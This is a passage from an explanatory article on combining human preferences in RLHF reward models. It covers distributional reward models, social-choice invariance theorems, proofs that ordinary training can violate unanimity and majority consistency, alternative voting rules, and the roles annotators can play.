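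Developers can also use the ranges to detect when a dataset mixes different contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' averages rather than from the spread within each response's range. With the average-and-spread version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 for the two together.

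However, DPL treats the scores of two responses as independent, even though the same person judges both. Suppose half of annotators would rate two nearly identical responses 9 and 8.9, and the other half would rate them 2 and 1.9. Everyone prefers the first response, but DPL would predict that only 75% do, because it draws the two scores independently.

A range also can't replace missing context. Pitis and colleagues point out that DPL doesn't resolve cases like the pineapple essay, where the two responses are equally good until the reader is known. Ranking by the 1st percentile is cautious for everyone, so it can reject a response that most people dislike but a particular user needs.

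*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends the idea with a reward model that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, so it can represent a response that some people rate very high and others very low. Its accuracy on standard benchmarks was 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models'. But those benchmarks have one correct choice per pair, so the gains don't show whether the predicted spread of ratings matches real disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly and found that reward models that predicted an average and a spread were only slightly better than guessing at identifying which pairs would divide annotators.

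## Which invariances can a rule for combining preferences have at once?

A developer who learns separate scores for each person or group still has to combine them if one chatbot serves everybody. The combined ranking shouldn't depend on anything arbitrary in the scores, such as the offset in each person's reward model. A rule for combining scores is invariant to a change in them if the change never alters the combined ranking.

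Suppose one annotator scores response y at 3 and response y′ at 1, and another scores them at 1 and 2. The table shows what happens when a developer adds or multiplies their scores.

| | Sum for y | Sum for y′ | Product for y | Product for y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second annotator's scores multiplied by 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| First annotator's scores raised by 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

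Changing the second annotator's unit reverses the ranking by sum but not the ranking by product, while moving the first annotator's zero does the opposite. If both the unit and the zero of each person's scale are arbitrary, the ranking under either rule can depend on an arbitrary choice.

### What each kind of scale permits

The economist Amartya Sen turned this into a general method, which Roberts (2006) reviews in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. The method lists the changes to people's scores that carry no information, then identifies which rules are invariant to all of them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) collect the main theorems in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. These theorems assume that the rule can handle any scores and ranks two responses using only the scores people give to those two, which builds in independence of irrelevant alternatives.

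The theorems also need some of the following conditions:

- Unanimity: a response that everyone scores higher must rank higher. The strong version also covers cases where some people score it higher and nobody scores it lower.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person gave which score.
- Continuity: small changes in the scores don't make the ranking jump.
- Separability: people who score both responses the same have no influence on how the two rank.

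| Changes that carry no information | Rules that remain | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A different monotone transformation for each person | Copying one person's ranking | Unanimity, continuity |
| A different constant and multiplier for each person | Copying one person's ranking | Unanimity, continuity |
| A different constant for each person, one multiplier for all | The sum, with any tie-break | Unanimity, anonymity |
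| One monotone transformation for all | The score at a fixed position, such as the lowest | Unanimity, anonymity, continuity |
| One constant and one multiplier for all | The sum | Strong unanimity, anonymity, continuity, separability, at least three people |
| A different multiplier for each person, positive scores only | A product, possibly weighted | Unanimity, continuity |
| A different multiplier for each person, any scores | Copying one person's ranking | Unanimity, continuity |

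**Separate scales.** The top row is a version of the theorem Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. When there are at least three responses, a rule that uses only each person's ranking cannot always produce a collective ranking while satisfying unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the condition that no single person always gets their way. Majority voting, for instance, can produce a cycle. If three people rank the responses in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, then two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

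Letting people report how strongly they feel doesn't help if everyone has their own unit and zero. Independence means that the rule can use only each person's scores for two responses when it ranks them, and multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying by 990 and subtracting 980 turns scores of 1 and 2 into 10 and 1,000. The rule can therefore use only the order of each person's scores, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

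Arrow accepted this limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen answered that someone judging which outcome is better for people may need such comparisons, even if a voting method can do without them.

**Comparable units.** Suppose each person's zero is arbitrary but a gap of 1 point means the same for everyone. In the original example, subtracting 1 from all scores leaves 2 and 0 for y, and 0 and 1 for y′. By anonymity, scores of 0 and 1 are as good as 1 and 0. But 2 and 0 are better than 1 and 0, since one person gains and nobody loses. So y must win, as it does under the sum. The same steps work for any scores from two people. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved the general result in 1977. Without anonymity, people's scores can have different weights in the sum.

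**Comparable levels.** If a developer can instead tell who is better off but not by how much, the rule has to follow the score at one position, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. Following the lowest gives the worst-off rule that Chakraborty and colleagues used to combine groups. Choosing that position requires a further condition, that people with lower scores count at least as much as people with higher ones. In the example, y and y′ tie because both have a lowest score of 1. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest scores, 3 for y and 2 for y′, and picks y.

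Ranking responses by the product of people's scores requires a ratio scale, on which zero is meaningful. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that it also requires positive scores, but reward models routinely give negative ones. Suppose two people score one response −1 and −2 and both score another response 1. The products are 2 and 1, so the product picks the response that both people like less. If scores can be negative, the only rules left are those that copy one person. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof of this result.

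Even fully comparable scores limit the choice of rule. Roberts points out that if scores of 10 and 10 for two people are as good as 8 and 14, then changing everyone's unit and zero in the same way makes 10 and 10 as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. A developer who would accept a small loss to one person for a larger gain to another, but not if both the loss and the gain were scaled up in proportion, needs a scale with a fixed unit and zero.

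### Which scale do reward models have?

If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, their scores have an arbitrary zero point but a definite unit, so adding the scores is the natural way to combine them. But the unit reflects how consistently a person chooses, which isn't always the same as how much they care. If one person chooses more consistently than another because they read carefully while the other is tired, their units differ for reasons unrelated to the value of the responses. The unit is then arbitrary too, and no acceptable rule is left.

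Measuring everyone's scores from the same reference response fixes the zero, but the ranking of two responses then depends on a third. Roberts considers it legitimate to use information from other options to estimate what the scores leave out. On this view, the Borda rule estimates the sum of people's scores from rankings alone by treating every step in a person's ranking as equally large.

### Does ordinary training respect unanimity and majorities?

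Most developers train one reward model on everyone's comparisons instead of combining separate scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested this method against two conditions from voting theory, unanimity and majority consistency. Majority consistency means that if the reward model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, training should return that ranking.

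If the reward model can give each response any score, training satisfies unanimity. When everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that response, so y has the higher Borda score. Training can still violate majority consistency. In the earlier example with five annotators, the majority ranking is a, b, c, but training puts b first.

Real reward models can't give each response an arbitrary score, because they calculate scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, which they call linear social choice, where the annotators' utilities and the reward model's scores are weighted sums of the same features. In this setting, ordinary training violates unanimity too.

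In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure using an example with one annotator and three responses. The annotator gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1. The reward model's squared weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on one feature means a smaller one on the other.

| Response | Features | Annotator's score | Trained model's score |
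|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| c | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training produces weights of about 1.00 and 0.06, which rank b above c, although the only annotator prefers c. Response a differs from b and c by about 1 point on the first feature, so a large weight on that feature makes the model much more confident about the two comparisons that involve a. Responses b and c are so similar that ordering them wrongly adds little to the loss. The total loss is 1.34, and no weights that rank c above b bring it below 1.49.

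Without the limit on the weights, one consistent annotator wouldn't cause this problem, because the model could keep enlarging the right weights until it fitted every comparison. But disagreement between annotators acts like a limit, because a large score gap increases the loss when some of them choose the other response.

The original example from Ge and colleagues relies on disagreement alone. One group gives both features a weight of 1, and the other dislikes the first feature and doesn't care about the second. The groups rank three responses, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), in opposite orders, and each response has a near-copy. If the first group makes up two-thirds of the annotators, the trained reward model gives the first feature a weight of about 0.45 and the second almost none. If the copy of (0, 0) is (−0.01, 0.02), both groups prefer it to the original, the first because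 its features add up to more and the second because it has less of the first feature, but the reward model scores it lower.

Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any of a broad family of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. They also tried a loss built from majority preferences, which is close to the common practice of training on majority labels. It is majority consistent but still violates unanimity. Every linear rule that depends only on which response wins each majority vote also violates unanimity.

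### Do larger models or better data restore unanimity?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, one whose score is a polynomial of the features, whatever its degree. In their construction, two annotators care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second. Among most of the responses, those with more of the first feature have much less of the second, so a low total of the two features predicts the majority's choices, and the trained model rewards it. One response has slightly more of both features than another, so all three annotators prefer it, yet the reward model scores it lower.

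The construction uses 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2, and more for higher degrees. The result also holds for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, where the number of responses grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it extends to the transformer networks inside real reward models. If so, every fixed model would have some dataset that causes a violation, but ordinary datasets might not cause one.

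Changing the data can help more than enlarging the model. For linear reward models, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training satisfies unanimity under three conditions:

1. The feature differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often.
2. All these differences have the same length.
3. At least two annotators have weights that point in different directions.

With such data, an annotator's loss depends only on the size of the reward model's weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own. Suppose the model ranked a pair against everyone's preference. Turning its weights towards the difference between the option everyone prefers and the other one, without changing their size, would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights and so lower every annotator's loss. The optimal model therefore never ranks a pair against a unanimous preference, even if nobody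 compared that pair.

Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length. In the example with one annotator, this alone would narrowly put c above b. Covering all directions equally is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Real training also changes the features themselves, so developers can't arrange the differences in advance.

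Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, a majority-consistent reward model has to match the larger group's preference on every pair. If 2% of annotators switched from the larger group to the smaller one, every ranking on which the groups disagree would reverse. A developer who wants rankings to stay stable across annotator pools therefore has a reason to avoid majority consistency.

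### Other voting rules

Changing the loss amounts to changing the voting rule. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses x, y, z, 35% rank them y, z, x, and 25% rank them z, x, y. Then 65% prefer x to y, 75% prefer y to z, and 60% prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda, as in ordinary training | y, x, z |
| Copeland, which counts majority wins | Three-way tie |
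| Kemeny, which minimises disagreement with individual choices | x, y, z |
| Maximal lottery | x 50% of the time, z 30%, y 20% |

An and colleagues propose losses for both Copeland's rule and Kemeny's. The Kemeny loss is close to 1 when the reward model orders a comparison wrongly and close to 0 when it orders it correctly, however large the score gap. The sign estimator from Aouad and colleagues also counts wrongly ordered comparisons, so it too follows Kemeny's rule when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

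An and colleagues' comparison of methods lists the Bradley-Terry loss as satisfying unanimity, which is true when every response can have any score. Ge and colleagues proved it false for linear reward models, so the other entries in the comparison may not hold for real reward models either. An and colleagues' results also describe the minimum of each loss. Training may never reach that minimum if the loss levels off, because its slope is almost zero where the model is confidently wrong.

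Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear reward models that satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency. It checks which rankings a linear model can produce instead of reducing a loss step by step, so it doesn't fit into the usual training process.

A maximal lottery gives each response a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are chosen so that no response or mixture of responses wins more than half of its comparisons against the lottery on average. In the example, the lottery picks x with probability 0.5, y with 0.2 and z with 0.3. Since z beats x 60% of the time, y beats x 35% of the time, and x against itself counts as half a win, the lottery wins 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of its comparisons against x. It also wins half of its comparisons against y and against z. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it.

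Nash learning applies this idea to a language model. It trains the model to win comparisons against versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty, instead of turning comparisons into scores. It avoids having to rank responses when majority preferences form a cycle, and it has the best possible worst-case distortion. But it doesn't give each response a score, so a developer can't use the result to filter a dataset. It is also no more stable when the annotator pool changes. With only two possible responses and no KL penalty, if the share of annotators who prefer one response falls from 51% to 49%, the model goes from always writing it to never writing it.

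Halpern and colleagues describe another approach that changes more gradually. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' percentages. If 60% of annotators prefer y to z, models with about 60% of the total weight rank y above z. The developer can show users several responses or pick one of the models at random each time.

### How often would the failures matter?

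Exact unanimity is rare in a large population. If each person independently has a 95% chance of preferring y to z, the chance that 100 people all prefer y is only 0.6%. Halpern and colleagues accept that unanimity is unlikely in practice, but argue that the unanimity condition still matters because it covers the clearest possible agreement, and every standard voting rule satisfies it.

A reward model that reverses a unanimous preference will usually also reverse one that nearly everyone shares, because changing a few labels changes the trained weights only slightly. These reversals can therefore matter even where unanimity is rare. Unanimity is common when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which a language model applies to each pair of responses. Hollender and Kraiczy have this setting in mind. Here, reversing a unanimous preference can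 mean scoring a response higher than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

A better defence is that the violations in these examples are small. The reward model puts b only 0.09 points above c, and the annotator values c only 0.05 points above b. An annotator whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula would pick b almost half the time, so there would be no unanimous preference to violate. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) proposes a version of unanimity that applies only when everyone prefers a response by more than a set margin. It covers new responses and new annotators as well as those in the training data. This version needs comparable units, because the margin only makes sense if a point means the same for everyone. Responses with similar features can also differ in important ways, such as in the dose of a medicine they recommend.

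Majority consistency also fails only in certain populations. Suppose that whenever most people prefer y to z, y does at least as well as z against every other response. Then y's Borda score can't be lower than z's, so ordinary training never ranks a pair against the majority when the model can give each response any score. Any population that fits the Bradley-Terry model has this property. The five annotators don't, because most of them prefer a to b but b does better than a against c. Such reversals happen only when groups have quite different tastes.

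### Who should choose the rule?

The conditions a rule should satisfy depend partly on why a developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension: they apply the designers' own judgement to more cases | People who judge as the designers would | Majority vote is usually enough |
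| Evidence about facts: they help find out what is true | People with relevant knowledge | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about opinion: they help find out what a community thinks | A representative sample | Keep the percentages |
| Authority: they decide on behalf of the public | A random, representative sample | A question of fairness, with majority rule as one starting point |

Majority voting suits factual questions because independent errors tend to cancel. If 11 people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time. When the developer wants to learn how annotators' opinions are split, majority voting would discard that information.

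OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, treated annotators as an extension of the designers. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' labels. Under this approach, a new annotator pool should give the same ranking, and if it doesn't, the annotators need better instructions. If the annotators' own judgments are authoritative instead, a new pool may legitimately give a different ranking.

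The annotators' role also affects which invariances make sense. If annotators are estimating the same fact, averaging their scores is reasonable. If they have authority as equal representatives, a developer may decide that someone who feels strongly shouldn't get more than one vote. Arrow's theorem then applies, because the rule can't use the strength of preferences, and the developer has to give up one of the theorem's conditions, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from the theorem that public input can't work, because which conditions matter depends on the decision.

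Coyne argues that some combinations of roles are incoherent. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the designers can't then claim that the result has the public's authority. He recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. Experts could judge accuracy as a matter of evidence, while a representative panel decides how a chatbot should handle contested moral questions.

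Someone still has to choose how to compare one person's scores with another's, and people may disagree about that too. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) studies rules for merging several people's opinions about such comparisons into one. Under mild conditions, if the opinions compare only levels and differences, the only possible rule is to adopt one person's opinion. With ratio scales, which have a meaningful zero, a product-type rule is possible. A developer can ask a representative panel to choose the scale, but the panel faces the same problem unless its members agree on a scale or share a meaningful zero.
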